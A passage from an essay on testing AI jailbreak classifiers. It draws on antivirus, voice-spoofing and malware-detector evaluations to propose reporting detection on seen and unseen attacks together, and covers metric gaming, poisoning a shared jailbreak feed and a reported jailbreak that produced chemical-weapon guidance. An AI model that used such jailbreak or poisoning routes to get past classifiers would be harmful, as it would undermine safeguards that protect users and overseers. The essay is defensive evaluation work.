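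Participation was voluntary, and the laboratory ran the test only if enough vendors joined. The number of products fell from 18 in 2012 to 17, 13 and finally 12. In the forum thread *AV-Comparatives*, which FleischmannTV (2015) started, a poster from Innsbruck, the laboratory's home city, wrote that some vendors without strong behavior blockers had stopped taking part. The poster also wrote that most vendors dislike tests in which they score low.

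The published scores give this explanation little support. Eight of the 18 products from 2012 were missing in 2015. Those eight had averaged about 80% in 2012, compared with about 82% for the ten that stayed. Five of the eight had gained nothing from behavior blocking or had not entered that part, but the same was true of six of the ten that stayed. Vendors may have had other reasons to leave, such as mergers or discontinued products. Whatever their reasons, a test that needs a minimum number of volunteers can easily end when vendors withdraw. AV-Comparatives' *Summary Report 2016* (2016) does not include the retrospective test in its list of the laboratory's main tests that year.

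AV-Comparatives now runs a Malware Protection Test with the products online. Its *Malware Protection Test September 2021* (2021) also gives detection rates for offline and online scans, because magazines and analysts often asked for them. Comparing these rates shows how much a product depends on its connection rather than how well it handles new malware. SE Labs has continued retrospective testing and published its method in *Predictive Malware Response Testing Methodology* (2020).

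### Fake voices and fingerprints

Some banks and other services identify customers by voice, and an attacker can try to fool them with artificial speech. In 2015, the organizers of the first ASVspoof challenge asked researchers to build detectors for it. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) describes the design. The organizers generated artificial speech with ten methods, S1 to S10. They included five of these, the "known" methods, in the training data and all ten in the final test. The test speakers were new for both known and unknown methods, so unfamiliar speakers alone could not explain a difference between the results on the two groups.

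Participants reported the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. *Using Deep Learning for Detecting Spoofing Attacks on Speech Signals* (2015), which describes one team's entry, reports very good results on the known methods and on most of the unknown ones. But on two of the five unknown methods, S8 and S10, the EER was 26.8% and 31.7%. Even if the detector had made no errors on the other three, the average EER for unknown attacks would have been 11.7%, with S10 alone contributing 6.3 points.

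The team could not have found this weakness in its development data, which contained only known methods. Results on that data were close to the final test results for known methods. Ordinary cross-validation gave the same false reassurance about Fomin's probes.

S10 was also the most difficult unknown attack for every classifier and set of audio features tested in *Spoofing Detection Goes Noisy* (2016). This may be because S10 did not use a vocoder, a component that generates sound from a description of speech, while most of the other attacks used the same one. If so, detectors could recognize several of the "unknown" attacks by a component they shared with the known ones.

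*Spoofing Detection Goes Noisy* reports results for unknown attacks in noisy recordings without S10, because that attack had so much influence on the average. Leaving it out makes sense for comparing features, since one extreme value can hide the other differences. But for a buyer, it would remove the most important warning. Listing the error rate for each attack method avoids having to choose whether to leave S10 out.

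The split changed which features looked best. RPS, a phase-based feature, beat MFCC, a standard one, on known attacks. On unknown attacks, MFCC beat MGD, another phase-based feature, and MGD beat RPS. A developer who chose between RPS and MFCC by performance on known attacks would have picked the worse one for unknown attacks.

The challenge's official metric averaged the EERs of the individual attacks, each calculated at its own threshold. An operator has to choose one threshold for all attacks, including those not yet invented, so the published averages could make detectors look better than they would be in use. A paired report avoids this by using the same threshold for both rates.

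The 2017 challenge used replayed recordings of real people instead of artificial speech, and its test data included 57 recording and playback configurations (*t-DCF*, 2018). The 2019 challenge covered both kinds of attack, and most of the speech-generation methods in its test set did not appear in the training data.

Fingerprint researchers made a similar change. LivDet is a series of competitions for software that distinguishes real fingers from fakes made of materials such as gelatin or latex. In 2015, its organizers tested the software on fakes made of familiar materials and added some made of materials missing from the training data. In 2017, they used entirely different materials for training and testing. This made the test stricter, but it no longer gave a result for seen attacks to compare with the result for unseen ones.

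The international standard for testing such detectors, ISO/IEC 30107-3, requires testers to report the share of missed attacks separately for each type of fake, so a vendor can't hide a weakness to one material behind a good average. But the standard groups fakes by how people make them, not by whether the developer trained on them. A report that follows it would show a buyer the result for the type the product detected worst, but not whether the developer had trained on that type.

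### Time order in malware research

Researchers who build Android malware detectors had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, which suggested that the problem was nearly solved. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that most of these experiments were unrealistic. A random split lets a classifier train on apps from the future, and usually puts at least one member of every malware family in the training data. They proposed three rules:

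- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period.
- The test data must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at 10% for Android.

The second rule prevents a classifier from separating malicious apps from harmless ones by age. If the malicious apps are older, a classifier can do this, for instance, by checking for newer Android functions. Fomin's one-sided datasets allowed a similar shortcut.

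The team tested two well-known classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. In the realistic test, they trained on 2014 and tested on the next two years. These are the F1 scores when training and test data contain the same share of malware:

| Evaluation design | Drebin, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | Drebin, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
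| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Trained on newer apps, tested on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Trained on older apps, tested on newer ones | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With a realistic share of malware, the random split inflated Drebin's F1 score by 0.33 and MaMaDroid's by 0.51. With 90% malware, the effect of time almost disappears because of how F1 is calculated. A program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on such data, so Drebin's 0.94 in the last row is no better than flagging everything. The same program would score 0.18 on data with 10% malware. An unseen test with too few harmless items can therefore hide the decline it is meant to measure, which is another reason for the paired report to include the false-positive rate.

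Pendlebury and colleagues summarize performance over time with AUT, the normalized area under a curve of monthly scores. A classifier whose F1 fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 would have an AUT of 0.7, as would one that stayed at 0.7 throughout. A buyer would also need the monthly scores, because the first classifier is much worse than the second by the end. The extended version of the paper, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. Piet and colleagues had a better result with jailbreaks, keeping detection above 99% by retraining every week.

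Results obtained under these rules can still overstate performance. The team counted an app as harmless if no antivirus engine flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and left out apps flagged by one to three. Those apps make up about 13% of the collection from which the team drew its data, and they are probably among the hardest to classify.

### What separate reporting needs

Separate reporting depended first on testers who were reasonably independent of the vendors. Antivirus laboratories take vendors' money, but AV-Comparatives charges every vendor the same fee and also receives public funding. Under version 1.3 of the *VB100 Methodology*, vendors normally cannot withdraw a product once data collection has begun, and Virus Bulletin publishes the result whether or not the product passes. AI safety also has independent evaluators, including MLCommons, FAR.AI and the UK AI Security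 Institute, but they mostly test whole models or systems. None of the programs described earlier tests stand-alone classifiers on a regular schedule.

Testers also need a steady supply of dated attacks. Antivirus laboratories exchange new malware daily. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry body, runs a shared feed that gave Virus Bulletin 1,200 to 1,300 samples on each day it was used. Piet and colleagues' ten-month record contains only about 900 jailbreaks from forums and prompt-sharing sites. Competitions such as Gray Swan's produce many more, but participants write them to win a prize, so they may differ from what ordinary attackers send.

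A shared feed for safety classifiers would also need protection from sabotage. In 2009 Virus Bulletin worried that a vendor could pass clean files from the test set to its rivals as if they were malware, so that the rivals would flag them and fail. Virus Bulletin removed several files that products had wrongly flagged in the past. Someone could likewise slip harmless prompts into a shared collection of jailbreaks and raise the false-positive rate of every classifier trained on it.

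Checking jailbreak samples would be harder than checking malware samples. Virus Bulletin scanned each file with several antivirus engines, accepted their consensus and examined doubtful cases by hand. If testers did the same with jailbreaks, they would have to examine most of the really new ones by hand, because most classifiers would miss them. Testers could instead check whether a prompt draws a harmful answer from a reference model, but a jailbreak that fails on one model may work on another.

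AI safety classifiers have no agreed list of known attacks. Antivirus vendors all had the WildList as a common target, and ASVspoof participants all received the same training data. Makers of safety classifiers choose or generate their own training data, so an attack that is unseen for one classifier may be seen for another. A dated public list of jailbreak techniques would give them a common minimum set of known attacks, and FAR.AI's 67 techniques would be a reasonable start. Classifier makers would still have to disclose when their training data ended and which other attacks it included.

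Finally, the tester must be able to freeze the product. An antivirus laboratory can disconnect a computer from the internet, and a tester could do the same with a small downloadable classifier such as Prompt Guard. For a hosted classifier, the vendor would have to keep an old version available and promise not to alter it. Vendors that update their classifiers daily would probably object, as antivirus vendors did, that a frozen version understates their customers' protection. To address this, the tester could run the same attacks on the frozen version first and the current version immediately after, and publish both results.

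## Whether reporting both figures would work as a disclosure rule

Makers of safety classifiers mostly decide for themselves which test results to publish. Artificial Analysis notes in its comparison of guardrail models that no common standard exists for evaluating them. A rule requiring vendors to report performance on both seen and unseen attacks would provide part of that standard, provided they could not easily satisfy it with flattering numbers.

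### What vendors and testers publish now

Disclosure varies a lot, even within one company. Anthropic's 2025 paper on its first Constitutional Classifiers reports results for attack techniques missing from the training data. In 2026, after returning its Claude Fable 5 model to service, Anthropic published a post about that model's cybersecurity classifiers. The post sorts requests into four categories and lists what the classifiers should block in each. It also describes a larger "safety margin" than in earlier models, meaning the classifiers block more harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. But it gives no detection rate or false-positive rate, so readers cannot tell how many more attacks the larger margin stops or how many legitimate requests it blocks.

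Testing companies differ too. Gray Swan tests whole models on private prompts and publishes the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which uses common jailbreak techniques.

| Publication | Results given | Treatment of unseen attacks |
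|---|---|---|
| Meta, Prompt Guard model card (2024) | Detection and false-positive rates | Separate rates for familiar and new datasets |
| Oblakov and colleagues, HiveTraceGuard-Pro (2026) | F1 and detection rates | Scores with and without prompts that overlap with the training data |
| Anthropic, Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Attack success rate, increase in refusals | Techniques missing from training |
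| Anthropic, auto mode (2026) | Miss rate before and after a fix | One figure for shared and withheld attacks together |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber safeguards (2026) | No error rates | None |
| Artificial Analysis, guardrail comparison | F1, detection and false positives on three public datasets | No information on which models trained on the datasets |
| Artificial Analysis, safety index (2026) | One index | One adversarial test combined with four public ones |
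| Gray Swan, hazard tracker (2026) | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Private prompts, with no seen rate for comparison |

Only Meta's card comes close to a paired report, and it is more than two years old.

The guardrail comparison was careful, but it does not establish whether the attacks were new to the classifiers. Artificial Analysis ran 15 models on the same 7,232 prompts and reported detection separately from false positives. But the three datasets date from 2023 and 2024, so any vendor could have trained on them. The research institute AI2 made both WildGuardTest, one of the datasets, and WildGuard, one of the classifiers tested. NVIDIA, which partnered in the work, made four of the 15 models, though Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently. Artificial Analysis's list of what future benchmarks need includes AI agents, images and audio, custom policies,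 and cost, but not attacks that the classifiers have never seen.

The largest developers also differ in how they report capability tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM reporting standard. Each report included useful details that the other two lacked. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that, apart from public benchmarks, the methods and results of biological-risk tests were often very opaque. These tests measure dangerous abilities rather than classifiers, but the same companies would have to report both figures under a disclosure rule.

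### What official and expert proposals ask for

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, comes closest to proposing such a report. It recommends that developers test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and publish the results by type of biological risk, along with the false-positive rate on harmless prompts. Developers would also report in a standard form how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs after a bypass. They would give results for each major way they offer a model, because its safeguards may differ between platforms. The summary of the recommendations does not ask for separate results on seen and unseen attacks. That distinction matters more with a shared benchmark, because every developer will want to do well on it and may train on similar prompts.

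In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a scheme for rating jailbreaks. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scheme grades each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. The scheme resembles CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws.

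One example of such a rating is a draft scale that Anthropic published a few months earlier. Testers score a jailbreak on four axes: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can obtain it. They add up the scores to get a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0, whatever its other scores.

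A severity rating describes one successful jailbreak, so it would complement a detection rate but cannot replace it. The invented classifier from the first section misses 80 of 200 unseen attacks, and a buyer would want to know whether any of those 80 gives attackers expert-level help. The rating is also a reason to keep publishing the seen rate. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for ease of obtaining it, while one known only to a trusted researcher gets zero. Missing an old public jailbreak is therefore worse, other things being equal, than missing a secret new one.

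*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports of jailbreaks, grade them and notify every affected company. It would publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long the fixes take. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has relevant experience and a stake in the matter. Because these statistics would describe failures after release, researchers could compare them with a paired report from the time of release to check how well the unseen rate predicts later failures.

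In the EU, developers of general-purpose AI can use a voluntary code of practice to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, commits developers to assess continuously whether their safeguards work and to report their measures to the EU's AI Office. The chapter's first commitment requires a safety framework with a "high-level description" of these measures, but does not prescribe particular error rates.

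Buyers of classifiers would learn little from these reports even if developers included both rates, because EU confidentiality rules protect what developers send to the AI Office. The chapter also covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, so a firm that sells only a small stand-alone classifier would fall outside it. The experts who led its drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

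None of these provisions requires a separate figure for unseen attacks, and neither does ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for detectors of fake fingerprints and similar fakes.

### What existing law already covers

US consumer-protection law already covers some exaggerated claims about accuracy. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a complaint against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general content. Workado claimed to have developed it with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the company had trained or tuned the underlying model only to classify academic writing.

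The case closely resembles a vendor advertising its performance on familiar text as if it applied to all text. However, the FTC's announcement does not explain how Workado arrived at 98%, so the 45-point difference may not measure the gap between performance on familiar and new text.

Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0, on 28 August 2025 according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Under the order, Workado may not make claims about the effectiveness of its detection products without competent and reliable evidence. It must also keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports for four years. Each violation of such an order can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

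The FTC could plausibly use the same reasoning against a vendor that advertised "blocks 95% of jailbreaks" based only on results for seen attacks. Workado claimed its accuracy held "across all types of text", according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), and a narrower claim would be harder to challenge. For example, a vendor that advertises 99% detection "on our held-out test set" may mislead a buyer who doesn't know what "held-out" means, but the statement can be true.

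The settlement binds only Workado, and no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) advises that evidence standards for AI performance claims are still developing but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. This information would include much of what a paired report contains. However, the order concerns claims that Workado chooses to make. A vendor that publishes no detection rate has no claim to support, so requiring vendors to publish one would take a new rule.

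### The case for a rule

Buyers have no good way to obtain the unseen rate themselves, and the seen rate is a poor substitute, as Fomin found with his probes. They also can't assume that a more capable model is better protected. Davies reports an R² of 0.097 between models' capability scores and their resistance to jailbreaks, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

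Vendors with good results on unseen attacks could publish them voluntarily, and buyers could then assume the worst about vendors that don't. This works only if buyers notice when these results are missing, and they may not, because vendors can use the label "held-out" loosely. Voluntary testing can also lose support, as AV-Comparatives' retrospective test did.

Reporting both figures seems inexpensive for a company that already tests its classifier. The company would need some new attacks, some harmless prompts to go with them and someone independent to run the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, argues more generally that evaluation results should be reported with their limitations instead of as complete measures of risk.

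A legislature could require vendors to report both figures, but large customers could act sooner by refusing to buy a classifier without them. Either way, supporters of the rule would have to answer several objections.

### Objections and replies

Vendors could define "unseen" to suit themselves. Fomin's Llama probe caught nearly every attack in one held-out dataset and fewer than half in another, and a vendor could truthfully report either result as performance on an unseen dataset. To prevent this, the rule should define the grades of novelty and require vendors to report results for every held-out set, or at least the average and the lowest. A vendor could still draw the boundaries of attack families so that close relatives of the "unseen" attacks stayed in the training data, but it would have much less opportunity to do so if an outside tester chose the attacks.

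Results from different private test sets are not comparable. If vendor A reports 60% and vendor B reports 70%, B's attacks may have been easier. A shared test solves this problem. Without one, each vendor could run an agreed, freely downloadable classifier on its private set as a reference, at the same false-positive rate. Suppose the reference catches 35% of A's attacks and 65% of B's. A's product beats the reference by 25 points and B's by only five, which suggests that A's product is better and was tested on harder attacks. This correction is rough, because the reference may suit one set better than the other. Even with no comparison between vendors, A's customers would still learn how far its detection rate falls on new attacks.

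Publishing a low figure could help attackers. From a rate of 60%, they could infer that new methods are worth trying on that product, but they could also discover this with a handful of attempts. A breakdown by attack family would help them more, because it would show which family the classifier handles worst. The vendor could publish the lowest family rate without naming the family, and give the full breakdown only to auditors. Testers already publish similar information about whole models, such as the cost estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Epoch AI accepts that developers may keep some details of biological-risk tests private to avoid spreading dangerous information, but doubts that this fully explains how little they disclose.

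Each test also makes the test set less useful for later tests. A vendor that retrains every week could not obtain a new set for every version, even if an independent custodian kept the prompts secret. A workable rule might require a full report, marked with the version and date, for each major release and at least once a year. Test sets would be cheaper to replace if the attacks were written as code that others could audit and use to regenerate them, as MLCommons (2026) plans, but the report would have to state that the new prompts use familiar techniques.

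The rule also conflicts with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal that companies regularly share data on jailbreaks, including datasets for making safeguards more robust. Sharing would probably protect users better than keeping the attacks secret, but every shared attack becomes a seen attack for the companies that train on it. Testers could measure detection before sharing the attacks, or keep back a random portion for the next test.

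Vendors will also try to improve whatever figure they have to publish. Ranking products by the gap between seen and unseen detection rates would reward poor detection of seen attacks, and ranking them by the unseen rate alone would reward flagging anything unusual. Requiring vendors to report both rates at the same threshold, and false positives on harmless prompts worded like the attacks, would expose both tactics. A vendor could still train heavily on prompts in the style of the tester's earlier sets.

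A pass mark would increase the reward for gaming and make chance a serious problem. If the mark were 60% on 200 unseen attacks, a classifier with a true detection rate of 58% would pass about 31% of the time. The rule should therefore require developers to publish both figures and let buyers decide what is good enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes developers' safety frameworks because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. That criticism is fair for decisions about releasing dangerous models, but a developer could set a minimum detection rate for unseen attacks in its own framework, with a margin for sampling error, without the disclosure rule setting one for everybody.

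Finally, vendors may fear that a published weakness will be used against them in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that documenting a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then xAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. He and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may partly explain why companies ignore such reports. If so, few vendors will volunteer a low unseen rate, which strengthens the argument for compulsory publication. Publishing only the seen rate is also legally risky, since a vendor that advertises it too broadly could face a case like Workado's.

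### A minimum form

A paired report needs enough detail for a reader to judge how new the attacks were and how precise the results are. Fixed tests can mislead buyers about how well a classifier handles determined attackers, so the form should also have a line for an adaptive test, even if the entry is "none". This is a completed form for the invented classifier. The detection counts come from the first section, and the other entries are also hypothetical. Ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

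| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and setting | Version 3.1 at its default threshold |
| End of training data | 1 March 2026 |
| Seen attacks | New prompts from the training datasets |
| Unseen attacks | Eight attack families absent from training, 25 attacks each |
| Writing of the unseen set | April 2026, by an independent tester |
| Custody of the unseen set | Same tester, which ran the classifier on its own machines |
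| Test date and earlier uses of the set | 1 June 2026, no earlier uses |
| Separate templates in the unseen set | 200 |
| Detection rate, seen | 950 of 1,000, or 95% (94% to 96%) |
| Detection rate, unseen | 120 of 200, or 60% (53% to 67%) |
| Seen-unseen gap | 35 points (28 to 42) |
| Lowest rate for one unseen family | 8 of 25, or 32% (17% to 52%) |
| False positives, ordinary prompts | 20 of 2,000, or 1% (0.6% to 1.5%) |
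| False positives, harmless prompts worded like the unseen attacks | 12 of 200, or 6% (3% to 10%) |
| Reference classifier, unseen attacks | 70 of 200, or 35% (29% to 42%) |
| Adaptive test | Search with up to 500 queries and access to scores succeeded on 34 of 40 requests, against 38 of 40 with no classifier |

A buyer should start with the unseen rate and the false positive rate. This classifier is clearly better than the reference on new attacks, but it wrongly flags 6% of harmless prompts that resemble them, so it probably relies partly on the attacks' wording. It gives little protection against someone who can make hundreds of attempts and see the scores.

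A vendor that wrote and ran the test itself could use the same form and put its own name on the lines for who wrote the test and who had custody of it. Buyers could then decide how much to trust the result. For a hosted classifier, the custody line should show that the vendor received the prompts.

### How precise the figures are

Small test sets give only rough results. For a detection rate p measured on n independent attacks, the usual 95% margin of error is

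margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Young wrote 145 new prompts for his study. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error with that many prompts is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 145), or about 8 percentage points. A guardrail that scored 50% on such a set could therefore have a true rate from 42% to 58%. When two guardrails run on the same prompts, a tester can compare them prompt by prompt, which usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them.

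The formula fails for a perfect score, because it gives a margin of zero. A better approach is to ask how high the true miss rate could be without making a perfect result very unlikely. If a classifier misses a share m of all attacks, the chance that it misses none of 145 is

(1 − m)¹⁴⁵

A classifier that misses 2% of attacks has about a 5% chance of catching all 145 in a test. A classifier with a perfect score on 145 attacks could therefore still miss 20 in every 1,000. Dividing three by the number of attacks tested gives the approximate upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect score, at 95% confidence. To support a claim that its classifier misses no more than one attack in 1,000, a vendor would need a perfect score on about 3,000 attacks.

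The gap is less precise than either detection rate, because it combines the uncertainty in both:

margin of gap ≈ 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200) ≈ 6.9 points

This gives the range of 28 to 42 points on the form. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unseen set. Raising the number of seen attacks from 1,000 to 10,000 would reduce the margin of error only to 6.8 points, but raising the number of unseen attacks from 200 to 800 would reduce it to 3.7, so a vendor with a limited budget should spend it on more unseen attacks.

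These calculations assume that every attack provides separate information. Many test sets contain variants of a few seed prompts, and a classifier that catches one variant is more likely to catch the others. If each seed has k variants, the number of independent attacks to which the set is equivalent is roughly

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between the results for variants of the same seed. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the classifier always catches either all variants of a seed or none.

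Suppose the 200 unseen attacks were ten variants each of 20 seeds, with a correlation of 0.5 within each seed. The effective sample size would be 200 ÷ 5.5, or about 36. The interval for the unseen rate would widen from 53–67% to about 44–76%, and the gap could be from 19 to 51 points. With a correlation of 1, the effective sample size would be 20. This is why the form includes a question about how many separate templates the set contains.

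The lowest family rate needs particular caution because chance alone can put it well below the true rate. If the classifier's true detection rate were 60% for all eight families, the lowest of eight results based on 25 attacks each would average about 46%. The 32% on the form is low enough to suggest a real weakness, but the tester should confirm it with more attacks from that family.

Confidence intervals also don't account for labeling mistakes. If 20 of the 200 unseen attacks were really harmless prompts that the classifier correctly let through, it would have caught 120 of 180 real attacks, or 67%. Mistakes by an automated judge can similarly distort the adaptive result. MLCommons found that the judge for version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark labeled 17.1% of unsafe answers safe and 29.7% of safe answers unsafe. With those error rates, a measured attack success rate of 50% would correspond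 to a true rate of about 38%. A vendor that uses such a judge should publish its error rates next to the result, or have people check the answers.
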